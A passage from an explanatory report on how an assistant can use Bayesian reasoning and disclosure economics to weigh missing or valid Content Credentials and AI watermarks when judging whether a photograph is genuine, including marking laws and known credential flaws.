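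A genuine iPhone photograph therefore has a reference picture only if its owner took two deliberate steps, one before taking the photograph. Most people who happen to film a flood won't have taken both. The new iPhone should hardly change the weight of a missing capture credential until many owners use the feature routinely.

Editing software also adds signals, which can end up on genuine pictures. Apple plans to add SynthID to most edited images later in 2026, depending on the edit. If many people use such tools on their holiday photographs, more genuine pictures will carry AI-origin marks, and a missing mark will be weaker evidence that a picture is genuine. In the earlier example, where 30% of fabricated pictures carry a readable mark, the likelihood ratio for finding none would fall from 1.43 to 1.29 if 10% of genuine pictures also carried one.

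AI generators vary widely in how they mark their output. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) describes how OpenAI pairs credentials with SynthID and how Google puts SynthID in its own image models. But in the September upload test, files from Kling had ordinary metadata and a visible logo, and files from Luma had only a visible logo. Someone can crop out a logo, and the assistant's provenance tools wouldn't register it even if it were left in.

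Messaging apps can remove or hide the credentials of both genuine and fabricated pictures. Goedecke says that sending a signed image as a Facebook message and downloading it again removes the credential. In September 2026, Google Messages began to show Content Credentials for photographs, videos and audio. *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026) notes that this works only in the Android app. A user who opens the same conversation in a browser can't see the credential and should treat the file as unchecked.

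Some credentials stop validating even though the file hasn't changed. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) describe a picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates and found that some files became unverifiable within months. An assistant checking an old file therefore can't assume that such files have readable credentials as often as they did when new.

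### What the marking laws require

The EU, China and California now require AI companies to mark their output, and California will also impose duties on platforms and camera makers. The last column of the table shows which rate each duty should raise.

| Law | Applies from | Main duty | Rate affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for AI systems already on the market | AI providers put machine-readable marks on generated content | f |
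| EU AI Act | 2 August 2026 | People who use AI professionally to make deepfakes disclose this visibly | Neither directly |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | AI services add visible labels and metadata, and platforms check for the metadata | f |
| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Large AI providers embed hidden marks and offer a free detection tool | f |
| California AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Large platforms show provenance data and do not knowingly strip it | g and f |
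| California AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025 | 1 January 2028 | Makers of new cameras and phones include provenance data by default | g |

All the duties now in force concern AI-generated content. In the near term, they should make a missing AI-origin mark count slightly more in a picture's favour, if the marks survive and the assistant can read them. They do almost nothing to make a missing capture credential more suspicious.

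The laws also have gaps. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that people can often remove the marks easily, and that the EU's disclosure duty exempts individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, which could cover many social media users. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large platforms, lists labels among possible ways to reduce risks but doesn't strictly require them.

California's later duties could change the calculation more. A platform that stops stripping credentials preserves those from both cameras and AI tools, and signing by default would include people who never open their camera settings. But the camera duty covers only new devices, so its effect will grow as people replace their phones. If half of all phones in use eventually sign by default and half of those signatures reach the assistant, g will be 25%. A missing credential would then lower a 90% estimate only to 87.1%.

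### Choosing the right class of files

Because g differs so much between sources, the assistant needs to estimate it for the particular source and kind of file. It can do this by multiplying the fraction of such files that the source signs, the fraction of those signatures that survive the route the file took, and the fraction of surviving signatures that the assistant's tools can read.

In the first example, a relative forwarded a bystander's photograph of the flood to the user through a messaging app, and nobody knows which phone took it. If 3% of such phones sign by default, a tenth of the signatures survive forwarding, and the assistant can read all of those, then g is 0.3%, and finding no credential lowers a 90% estimate to 89.97%. Even if half of all phones signed, g would be only 5% and the estimate would fall to 89.5%. If the app removes every credential, the estimate doesn't change.

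Original files from an outlet that signs its work are much more likely to carry a readable credential. IPTC's *media provenance* page reports that France Télévisions has begun to sign its daily news broadcasts, and IPTC says that Ukraine's public broadcaster also signs its journalism. Imagine an outlet that signs 99% of its photographs and delivers 98% of those signatures intact on its own website. A user sends the assistant a file that supposedly came directly from that website, and the assistant can read the outlet's credentials but finds none. Here g is 97%. If fabricated files never carry a readable signal, the likelihood ratio is 0.03, and the estimated probability that the file is genuine drops from 90% to 21%.

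How the file reached the user matters as much as which outlet published it. If the user has only a screenshot of the outlet's photograph, no credential could have survived, so the estimate should stay at 90%. The assistant often won't know how the user got the file. If half of the genuine files that users attribute to this outlet are originals and half are screenshots, g is 48.5% and finding no credential lowers the estimate to 82%. It is therefore worth asking the user where the file came from before drawing any conclusion.

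A policy of signing also doesn't guarantee that an outlet's signatures work. IPTC (2026), which promotes signing, publishes the Metawatch results for its own website. In the November crawl, four of the site's five most recent lead images had a credential signed by IPTC, but all four failed validation for some reason other than an altered image, an expired certificate or an unlisted signer. The fifth had no credential, so an assistant that assumed a g of 99% for IPTC's images would have treated it with great suspicion.

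Five images are also too few to estimate a rate. With four credentials in five images, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99.5%. If an assistant starts out 90% confident that an image is genuine, a missing credential would lower that confidence to about 87% if the true share is 28%, and to about 4% if it is 99.5%. Before drawing a strong conclusion from a missing credential, an assistant needs a recent count over many of the outlet's own files, obtained by the same route and checked with the same tools.

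The assistant would ideally know the rate for this outlet, file type, route and month, but nobody will have counted enough files for that. A broader class of files with a measured rate is usually better than an exact match with a guessed one. When the broader class mixes sources that sign with sources that don't, the assistant should use a range for g instead of the average.

### How common fabrication is to begin with

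The prior probability that an item is genuine is separate from how often items carry provenance signals, and it usually affects the final estimate much more.

The closest measurement for the flood photograph comes from the same study by Rijsbosch and colleagues. In August 2026 they collected posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube with search words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and examined a random sample of 400 by hand. They classed 43, or 11%, as deepfakes, which EU law defines as realistic generated or manipulated content that would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The 90% starting point in the earlier examples is roughly in line with this.

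The match is only approximate. The legal definition doesn't require intent to deceive, so the 43 posts may include some that nobody meant to pass off as real. The researchers also counted a post only if they could see clear signs of generation or manipulation, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. A post that isn't a deepfake may still not be genuine, for instance if it shows an old flood under a new date.

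AI content is much more common than deceptive AI content. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that in June 2025 the research group AI Forensics found AI-made material in about 25% of the top search results for ordinary hashtags on Instagram and TikTok. In their own full sample of 500 posts, which included searches for AI-related words, 177 posts were wholly or partly generated or manipulated, but only 75 were deepfakes. The rest included infographics, illustrations and obviously unreal scenes.

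Total output is an even poorer guide. *Measured from the feed* (2026) combines figures from several providers to estimate that people generate about 6.2 billion AI videos a year, 3.8 billion of them with xAI's Grok Imagine. The total doesn't show how many they posted or tried to pass off as real. An assistant that treated the share of AI content as the share of fabricated content would start out far too suspicious.

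Fabricated items are probably more common among those users bring to an assistant than in an ordinary feed, because people tend to ask about a picture when something about it seems odd or a lot depends on it. There seems to be no published count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that systematic data on the prevalence of harms from AI-generated content "remains limited", and the missing data include much of what an assistant would need here.

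Notes that X users attach to misleading posts give a rough idea of what disputed material looks like. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) studied five years of posts with such notes, and Rijsbosch and colleagues report that 11% of the notes referred to AI generation. So most disputes were apparently about something else, such as a false caption or a misleading claim. AI video was rare in some of those years, so the current share could be much higher.

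Suppose that 40% of the pictures users submit for checking are fabricated, compared with 10% in the feed, and the rest are genuine. The assistant should then start from a 60% probability that a submitted picture is genuine, instead of 90%. If g is 0.54%, as in the November news crawl, and fabricated pictures never carry a credential, finding none lowers that 60% to 59.9%. Misjudging which population the picture came from could therefore shift the assistant's answer by 30 percentage points, while the missing credential shifts it by about a tenth of a point.

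## How deceivers' choices change what a missing credential shows

The share of fabricated pictures that carry a readable signal, f, differs from most base rates because the people who make those pictures can lower it. Someone passing off an AI image as a news photograph has a reason to avoid a mark that someone making a birthday card doesn't. Because deceivers choose which signals their material carries (adversarial selection), the unsigned pictures that reach an assistant are not a random sample.

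### Why the average marking rate is the wrong number

The value of f should be the share of deceptive AI images that reach the assistant with a readable AI-origin mark, not the share of all AI images, because most AI images deceive nobody. Suppose that 60% of all AI images carry a readable mark, but only 5% of deceptive ones do, and that genuine photographs never carry one. With f at 5%, finding no mark is 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, times as likely for a genuine photograph as for a deceptive AI image, and an estimate of 90% that an image is genuine rises only to 90.5%. Setting f to 60% would give a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5, and raise the estimate to 95.7%.

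Marks can be much rarer among deceptive AI images than among AI images overall. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI images are deceptive, and 5 of those carry marks, as do 595 of the other 900. An audit of all 1,000 images would correctly report that 60% are marked, but an assistant that used this figure to estimate how often deceptive images carry marks would be twelve times too high, because the rate for those images is 5%.

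The 5% could come from a mixture of careless and careful deceivers. Suppose one fabricated picture in twelve comes from a careless deceiver. If those pictures carry marks at the ordinary rate of 60% and the rest carry none, f is 5%. Careless deceivers are probably more common among people posting hoaxes for fun than in a funded political campaign. The assistant should therefore give a missing AI-origin mark less weight when somebody would gain a lot from deceiving people.

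Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model why some creators hide their use of AI. Viewers discount content with an AI label, but they also penalise creators caught hiding AI use, and the platform doesn't catch everyone. A creator therefore weighs the certain loss from a label against the possible loss from getting caught. As an invented example, suppose an ordinary creator would lose 20% of the audience by labelling and 60% if caught hiding, and the platform catches half of those who hide. Hiding would lose 30% on average, so this creator accepts the label. A label would defeat the purpose of a fake flood photograph, so its maker would hide the use of AI even if detection worked nine times in ten.

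Platform labels may lower f further. If a platform has already labelled an image as AI-generated, users have less reason to ask an assistant about it, so marks will be rarer among the fakes they submit than among the fakes in the feed. A developer could estimate f by counting marks on pictures that fact-checkers have exposed, although careless fakes are probably overrepresented among them.

Goedecke draws a stronger conclusion, that marking only AI images is pointless because anyone who wants to pass one off as real can remove the signature. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) accepts that watermarks are limited as forensic evidence but argues that they can help with the volume of commercial AI output. These positions are compatible, because a mark can help a platform sort millions of harmless AI images even if its absence barely helps an assistant judge one suspicious photograph.

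*From Forensics to Ecosystems* points out that an AI watermark needs to be hard to remove, whereas a traditional watermark that vouches for content needs to be hard to forge. A deceiver wants to avoid the AI-origin mark but would like to have a capture credential. Deceivers who plan carefully therefore weaken the evidence from a missing AI-origin mark much more than the evidence from a missing capture credential. The lack of a capture credential keeps its weight as evidence as long as honest sources usually have one and deceivers struggle to get one.

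### Why silence is bad news when everyone has proof

Economists have studied what a buyer should conclude when a seller could prove a product's quality but doesn't. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can reveal or conceal each piece but cannot misreport it, and his commission grows with how much the buyer purchases.

In a simpler version of the argument, five sellers have products of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each has a certificate that proves the number. If buyers assume that a seller who shows no certificate has average quality, which is 3, the sellers with 4 and 5 will show theirs. The remaining three average 2, so the seller with 3 gains by showing a certificate too. The last two average 1.5, so the seller with 2 does the same. Only the seller with 1 has no reason to show a certificate, and buyers correctly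 assume that a seller who shows none has quality 1.

Economists call this process unravelling. In Milgrom's model it ends in full disclosure, because the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes any information the salesman withholds is unfavourable. Sanford Grossman made essentially the same argument, as Milgrom acknowledges, in *The informational role of warranties and private disclosure about product quality* (1981).

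For photographs, the result supports treating any unsigned image as fabricated if every honest source can sign without expense, effort or risk and every signature reaches the assistant. Under those conditions, honest sources would all sign to avoid being confused with deceivers.

But Milgrom's argument assumes that the buyer can detect when the seller is holding something back. Milgrom mentions that the amount of data a seller has might vary in a way the buyer cannot verify, but does not explore that case.

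### Why the argument fails when honest sources may have no proof

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied a version of that case in which managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their firm's price but not its future earnings. Investors in the model don't know whether a silent manager has any information to release. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) extends the analysis and also finds that some managers disclose while others stay silent.

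In the example of the five sellers, suppose now that only half of all sellers have a certificate, regardless of quality, and that buyers cannot tell which half. The sellers who show no certificate are then a mix of those who have none, whose quality averages 3, and those who are hiding a low one. If the sellers with certificates for 1 and 2 hide them, the average quality of all silent sellers is about 2.6. A certificate for 3 is still worth showing, but a certificate for 2 is not, so the unravelling stops there. Silence lowers the buyer's estimate from 3 to about 2.6, rather than to 1.

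A silent seller in this example is like an unsigned photograph. An honest source may have had no way to sign, while a deceiver either never had a capture credential or removed an AI-origin mark. In all three cases, the assistant sees an unsigned photograph.

To apply the model, let q be the chance that an honest source can sign in a form that will reach the assistant and that it can read. Let r be the chance that a source who can do so is willing to. Their product, qr, is the readable rate g from the earlier formula. If fabricated photographs never carry a readable signal, then

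likelihood ratio of silence = 1 − qr

If half of honest sources can sign and 40% of those are willing to do so, qr is 20% and the ratio is 0.8. An estimate of 90% then falls to 87.8%. The table shows the result for other values, again starting from 90%.

| Honest sources able to sign (q) | Half of them willing (r = 50%) | Nine in ten willing (r = 90%) | All willing (r = 100%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
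| 10% | 89.5% | 89.1% | 89.0% |
| 50% | 87.1% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| 90% | 83.2% | 63.1% | 47.4% |
| 100% | 81.8% | 47.4% | 0% |

The bottom right cell shows the Grossman and Milgrom result. Moving away from that cell in either direction quickly makes a missing credential weaker evidence. If every camera could sign but half of honest photographers chose not to use the feature, an unsigned photograph would still have an 81.8% chance of being genuine.

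### Why willingness differs between sources

The value of r depends on what signing costs a source and what the source gains from it. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) combine several disclosure models, including ones with uncertain information like Dye's, by giving each sender a random disclosure cost that the receiver cannot see exactly. In their model, disclosure becomes more common as these costs and other frictions fall, and in some cases everyone discloses even though it is costly. So a cost such as lost privacy doesn't always stop honest sources from signing, but the assistant can't assume r is near 100% just because the cost of signing has become low.

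Some of the best sources may have the least reason to sign. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes two field studies with this pattern. Top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, while schools in the middle were the most likely to. The highest-rated restaurants left out their hygiene ratings, while restaurants slightly below them used theirs to stand out. A famous photographer whose pictures everyone already trusts may similarly not bother with credentials, and a language model shouldn't treat that as an admission that the pictures are fake.

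Chen and Jin (2026), in *When Public Signals Backfire*, studied a related effect in theory and in a laboratory experiment. Receivers saw a public signal related to the sender's private information before they interpreted the sender's silence. When the signal was more favourable, senders disclosed less, and receivers made higher guesses about those who stayed silent. The signal could leave receivers less informed than they would be without it, mostly when it was accurate enough to shift beliefs but too noisy to replace disclosure. An assistant's other checks could have this effect on photographs. If sources expect the assistant to vouch for a picture based on its caption and the weather that day, fewer of them will sign it.

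Deceivers also choose whom to impersonate. A fake attributed to an agency that signs nearly everything will look suspicious without a signature, so its maker has a reason to attribute it to an anonymous bystander instead. Suppose 1,000 pictures are attributed to bystanders, 900 of them genuine, and deceivers add 50 fakes that they would previously have attributed to an agency. The chance that a picture in this group is genuine falls from 90% to 85.7%. If bystanders almost never sign, the likelihood ratio of a missing credential is still close to 1. An assistant should therefore lower its prior that a bystander picture is genuine, but not the likelihood ratio as well, because that would count the same doubt twice.

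### Are people sceptical enough of silence?

The theory assumes that receivers think through why a sender might be silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. In each round, the sender received a whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to the receiver or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

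Under full unravelling, senders would reveal every number except perhaps a 1, so a receiver who sees nothing should guess 1. A receiver who ignores the sender's motives would guess 3, the average of all five numbers. If senders hid every 1 and 2 and showed the rest, a receiver who saw nothing should guess 1.5.

Senders in the experiment revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when a sender withheld a number, at least without repeated feedback, so withholding a low number could benefit the sender.

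This does not mean an assistant should become more suspicious of unsigned photographs. Every sender in the game had a number and could show it for free, so q was 100%, and nobody had a privacy reason to hide a 5. A receiver who learned to distrust silence in the game and did the same on social media would often be wrong, because most honest photographers have no credential to show.

The finding about feedback may transfer better. Receivers in a laboratory can learn the true number after each round, but people who ask about a flood photograph often never learn whether it was genuine. An assistant usually doesn't get this feedback during the conversation either. It could therefore give a missing credential too little weight as signing becomes common, or too much before then, and the error could go unnoticed.

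It is also uncertain whether language models share the human error. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had models play the court in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. The models updated their belief in the defendant's guilt as the prosecution presented evidence over three rounds. Large models followed Bayes' rule fairly closely without special instructions, while smaller ones were noisier.

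But the prosecution in that test eventually presented all the evidence, and only the order varied, so the models never had to infer why something was missing. A model could do well on the test and still treat every missing credential as meaningless or as proof of forgery.

### What happens if assistants penalise unsigned material

So far this report has treated q and r as facts about the world that the assistant tries to estimate. If millions of people use assistants to judge photographs, the assistants' behaviour will affect r, because sources who expect unsigned photographs to be disbelieved have more reason to sign theirs.

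Suppose that 900 of 1,000 photographs are genuine and 100 are fabricated, and that 90% of honest sources can sign. Signing takes effort or reduces privacy, so each of these sources needs a minimum gain in credibility to make it worthwhile. This minimum is spread evenly across sources from 0 to 50 percentage points. A source signs if the signature would raise the assistant's estimate that the photograph is genuine by more than that source's minimum. Suppose also, for now, that deceivers never obtain signatures, so the assistant fully believes signed photographs.

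If the assistant gives accurate estimates, signing can settle at about a quarter of the sources able to sign. That produces 203 signed photographs and 797 unsigned ones, of which 697 are genuine, so an unsigned photograph has an 87% chance of being genuine. A signature adds about 12.5 points to that chance, which exceeds the cost of signing only for that quarter of sources, so nobody has a reason to change.

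Suppose the assistant now imposes a penalty and rates every unsigned photograph at 47%. Signing raises a photograph's rating by 53 points, enough to make it worthwhile for every source that can sign, so all 810 do. The unsigned group shrinks to 90 genuine photographs and 100 fabricated ones, so the 47% rating becomes accurate. If the assistant then dropped the penalty and returned to accurate estimates, those 810 sources would keep signing.

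The best argument for penalising missing credentials is that a penalty can move honest sources to a stable habit of signing, which accurate estimates alone might never bring about. A penalty also fits Goedecke's goal of making an unsigned photograph "rare and suspicious", although Goedecke expects this to come mostly from regulation of cameras and platforms. A column on VoxEU, a policy site for economists, discusses the laboratory experiment and similarly advises policymakers to "help customers to understand the sound of silence."

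The example is sensitive to its assumed costs, however. If the highest costs were 60 points instead of 50, signing would fall back to about a fifth of able sources once the penalty ended. Making signing cheaper might also help less than expected. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) describes an earlier model in which nearly everyone obtains evidence as the cost approaches zero, but in its own model the sender still chooses a particularly uninformative kind of evidence.

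A penalty for missing signatures also makes a signature more valuable to deceivers, and some will find ways to get one. If half of the 100 fabricated photographs in the example had valid signatures, a signed photograph would be 94% likely to be genuine and an unsigned one 64%. The gain from signing would fall from 53 percentage points to 30. Among sources able to sign, the 40% with higher costs would then have reason to stop signing.

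### Who pays for the penalty

The penalty first harms honest sources who haven't yet started signing. When it begins, the assistant rates 697 genuine photographs at 47%, which is 40 points below the correct figure of 87%. This unwarranted distrust lasts until the sources start signing, which could take years for those who need a new phone.

The 90 honest sources who can't sign are at a permanent disadvantage. Even after everyone else has adopted signing and the assistant's estimates are accurate, their photographs are slightly more likely to be judged fabricated than genuine. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) finds a similar disadvantage in a different disclosure model, where senders with little data face scepticism even when they are truthful. *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (2025) warns that rewards for verified content may favour creators with more resources.

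Gregory works at WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, and recalls that about fifteen years ago people were dismissing real footage from Syria and elsewhere as false. WITNESS and the Guardian Project, which builds privacy tools, responded by developing software for trustworthy capture, now called ProofMode, and argued that every camera should have such a mode. Gregory later helped write *Ticks or it didn't happen*, a WITNESS report that assessed tools like this against fourteen dilemmas. The title refers to the danger that people will disregard footage without a verification mark.

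Penalizing all content that lacks a credential would recreate the problem ProofMode was meant to solve. An official filmed beating a protester could call the video doubtful because it has no credential, and the assistant's assessment would support that claim. The witnesses with the best reasons not to sign their footage often film this kind of event.

Suppose that half of such witnesses could sign but only 5% of those dare to. The likelihood ratio is then 0.975, and a missing credential lowers a 90% estimate only to 89.8%. If the assistant instead assumed that 90% of those able to sign would do so, because most holiday photographers are willing to, it would lower the estimate to 83.2% and penalize the witness for being careful.

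Goedecke answers the privacy objection by arguing that whistleblowers probably remove ordinary metadata from their pictures already and can remove a credential just as easily. Goedecke also argues that a record of origin helps them answer the accusation that a picture is AI-generated. But a whistleblower can't remove the credential from a copy and also use it to show where that copy came from. If unsigned pictures become rare and suspicious, as Goedecke hopes, removing the credential protects the whistleblower's identity but makes people less likely to believe the whistleblower.

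Better design can make this choice easier. Gregory praises Apple's Reference Image for separating trust in an image from the identity of its maker. Every finished reference picture carries the same Apple signature, and the system doesn't need the photographer's location. If witnesses trust that protection, more of them may be willing to sign, which would raise r without any penalty. The design doesn't help people whose phones lack the feature, so q remains a limit.

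Another option is to encourage signing where it is easiest and matters most. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) recommends giving priority to material such as official announcements, election information and widely read news, while accepting that much of the internet will remain unauthenticated. Institutions that publish such material usually have the resources to sign it and seldom need to hide who they are. Once an election office signs all its announcements and the signatures reach readers, an assistant can strongly doubt an unsigned announcement attributed to that office without also doubting a bystander's unsigned video of a polling station.

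Giving this job to an assistant at all is also a problem, because a user who asks whether a photograph is real wants the assistant's best estimate. If the evidence supports 87%, an answer of 47% is false, even if it might encourage more people to sign their photographs. Regulators and platforms can promote signing openly, through rules for cameras or better placement for signed posts, and can make exceptions for people at risk. An assistant can tell users that signing would make their own photographs easier to verify, and it can lower its estimates for unsigned photographs as measured values of q and r rise.

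## How much a valid signature should raise confidence

If the flood photograph has a valid capture credential, Bayes' rule applies as it does when the credential is missing. The likelihood ratio is the share of genuine photographs that reach the assistant with a valid capture credential, divided by the share of fabricated ones that do. The second share is the misuse rate.

Suppose 0.2% of genuine photographs and 0.001% of fabricated ones arrive with a valid capture credential. A valid credential is then 200 times as likely on a genuine photograph as on a fabricated one, and it raises a 90% estimate that a photograph is genuine to 99.94%. If 0.1% of fabricated photographs have one instead, it is only twice as likely on a genuine photograph, and the estimate rises to 94.7%. A missing credential is almost no evidence in either case. Rare signatures can therefore be strong evidence, as long as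 deceivers obtain them much less often than honest photographers do.

The misuse rate is hard to measure because it is so small. Suppose fact-checkers examine 3,000 fabricated photographs and find no valid capture credential on any of them. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as 3 divided by the number examined, or 0.1%, so they couldn't rule out a ratio as low as 2. To support a ratio of 200 by counting alone, they would need about 300,000 fabricated photographs with no misuse. The assistant therefore has to judge partly by how hard it would be to get this particular signature on a fake.

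### Reading what the signer signed

A valid signature from an image generator is strong evidence that AI made the picture. In IPTC's July survey of news sites, OpenAI had signed more images than anyone else. An assistant that checks only whether a picture has a valid signature mixes evidence that the picture is a real photograph with evidence that it isn't. The table shows this with invented counts for pictures presented as photographs.

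| What the valid credential indicates | Per 100,000 genuine | Per 100,000 fabricated | Likelihood ratio | A 90% estimate becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A camera took the picture | 200 | 1 | 200 | 99.94% |
| A person edited a file of unknown origin | 100 | 50 | 2 | 94.7% |
| An AI tool generated the whole picture | 5 | 2,000 | 0.0025 | 2.2% |
| Any of the above | 305 | 2,051 | 0.15 | 57% |

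An assistant that treated "signed" as one observation would use the last row. It would cut its confidence in every signed picture to 57%, including those that came straight from a camera.

How much a valid signature should raise confidence depends first on who issued the certificate behind it. Anyone can make a certificate, so deceivers can produce any number of intact records from issuers that are not on the accepted list. Accepted certificates also come in two generations. C2PA froze its interim list for early products on 1 January 2026, and it encourages tools to distinguish those older certificates from the ones issued under its conformance program, which sets security requirements for products.

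C2PA's guidance for developers requires every standard record to include an action showing whether the signer created the content or opened an existing file. Newly created content also needs a source type, such as "AI-generated". For an opened file that had no credential, C2PA's specification provides the status code "ingredient.unknownProvenance". The record for such a file is evidence of the edits made after somebody opened it, but not that a camera took the picture, so it belongs in the table's second row.

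The third thing to read is the security level. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, there are currently two levels, and the signing certificate states which one applies. Level 2 requires stricter controls, including hardware-backed ones, according to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate vendor SSL.com.

Hardware matters because a deceiver may own the signing device. Young and colleagues note that the owner of an ordinary PC can alter any program on it, including the one that writes the credentials. A security chip can stop the owner from copying the key, but it does little to stop an unauthorised program from using it. Phones are easier to secure because Android and iOS can detect whether the owner has broken the system's protections. Signing is safest in a well-run data centre, which suits AI companies because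 their images are generated there. A camera in a flooded street, however, may have no connection to one. Deceivers most want to forge camera signatures, which come from devices they can tamper with more easily.

A security level is only a rough guide to the misuse rate. Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification is based largely on what companies report about their own products, with no examination of the source code.

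### A camera that signed a fake

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a security problem eight days later. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode and used it to get a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon suspended the service, then told users by email that it would invalidate the certificates already on their cameras and that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

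Cancelling a certificate in this way is called revocation, and it works only if the verification tool checks for it. PetaPixel reported that the available tools didn't check by default, although Horshack's images failed verification once the check was turned on. Months after the revocation, Golaszewski and colleagues found that Adobe's Inspect tool still displayed the signature on Horshack's AI image as valid. Another certified tool displayed it as invalid, and neither tool indicated that the certificate had been revoked.

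C2PA made the online check optional because asking a server about a certificate can reveal which file somebody is examining. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that downloadable lists of revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but the specification forbids them.

A tool that skips the revocation check should report the code "signingCredential.ocsp.skipped", and an assistant should look for that code. Suppose that 10 in 100,000 fabricated photographs carry a capture credential that looks valid, 9 of them from revoked certificates, while 200 in 100,000 genuine photographs carry a valid one. A credential that passes is then about 20 times as common among genuine photographs as among fabricated ones if the tool skips the check, and 200 times as common if the tool performs it.

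A language model should treat a photograph signed with a revoked certificate roughly as it would an unsigned one, because revocation is not evidence of forgery. When Nikon revoked its certificates, the revocation covered every honest photograph its customers had signed with them.

Other cameras may have undiscovered flaws, and even a small chance of a serious one removes most of the signature's strength. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the misuse rate is 0.001%, but sees a 10% chance that an undiscovered flaw has raised it to 0.1%. The average misuse rate is then 0.0109%, which lowers the ratio from 200 to about 18. Averaging the two ratios, 200 and 2, would give about 180, which is wrong because the uncertainty is about the misuse rate.

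This hardly matters for the flood photograph, since a ratio of 18 still raises 90% to 99.4%. It matters much more for a picture of something improbable. A ratio of 200 raises a starting estimate of 10% to 96%, but a ratio of 18 raises it only to 67%.

A camera that works correctly can also sign a misleading picture if someone points it at a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a check for whether the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject or a flat display. As of December 2026, the service covers only still images. Without such a check, a capture credential shows only that a camera photographed something, which might have been another picture.

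### The date and place are the weakest parts

The user's question about the flood depends heavily on the caption's date and town, and a credential may protect those details less well than it protects the pixels. Golaszewski and colleagues carried out the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols, modeling them mathematically and searching for ways to break their guarantees. They found that nothing in the signed data refers to the trusted timestamp, so someone can replace the timestamp without the checker noticing.

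An honest timestamp authority certifies only the current time, so replacing an old picture's timestamp would normally make the picture look newer, which would help someone pass off last year's flood as yesterday's. The new timestamp still shows that the file existed by that date, but it can't show that the file didn't exist a year earlier.

A valid signature may not cover a photograph's location. The standard lets a signer exclude parts of a file from the hash, partly so people can remove private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put the GPS position in an excluded region. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the position in a signed photograph, and a certified checking tool displayed the false location without warning. The specification has codes for extra excluded regions, such as "assertion.dataHash.additionalExclusionsPresent". An assistant that sees one of these codes should find out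 what the region contains before relying on a location.

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. They show that these attacks are possible but not how often deceivers use them, and the likelihood ratio depends on that frequency. Their conclusion is persuasive when a credential would have to settle a question alone. An assistant that combines the credential with other evidence can still give it considerable weight, especially on whether a camera took the picture. Golaszewski and colleagues also report that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of their fixes. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

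### Reversal attacks

Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" for attacks that make authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. In one of their examples, which requires no forgery, someone uses an AI editing tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph, and the tool accurately records that AI modified the picture. If a website then displays only "AI-modified", people may dismiss the whole photograph as fake.

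An AI-origin mark is weaker evidence of fabrication when somebody would benefit from discrediting a real picture, because they can circulate retouched copies that carry the mark. If 2% of fabricated protest pictures and 0.1% of genuine ones carry a mark for AI editing, the likelihood ratio is 1 to 20, and the mark lowers a 90% estimate that a picture is genuine to 31%. If the protesters' opponents circulate enough retouched copies that 1% of the genuine pictures carry the mark, the ratio is 1 to 2 and the estimate falls only to 82%.

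As a remedy, Young and colleagues propose showing where the edit occurred, with a thumbnail of the original. An assistant can use the same details. If the record shows that AI changed only a patch of sky, the edit doesn't make the water in the street any less credible.

In the opposite attack, someone removes the marks from an AI image and uses a stolen certificate to sign it as a camera photograph. The defence depends on someone discovering the theft and on checking tools updating their certificate lists. Until then, even a thorough tool may show the fake as authentic, which is another reason to allow for undiscovered misuse.

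In a third example, an attacker changes the date on an unsigned photograph, and a tool displays the false date as if it were reliable provenance. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, so an assistant that finds a date should check whether a signature covers it. If none does, the assistant should trust the date no more than it would trust a caption.

### When a credential and a watermark disagree

Separate tools usually check credentials and watermarks, so the two can contradict each other without either tool detecting it. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) created such cases deliberately in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, added an invisible watermark, and signed two versions of each. One version's record disclosed the AI model, and the other's mentioned only an edit in a photo program.

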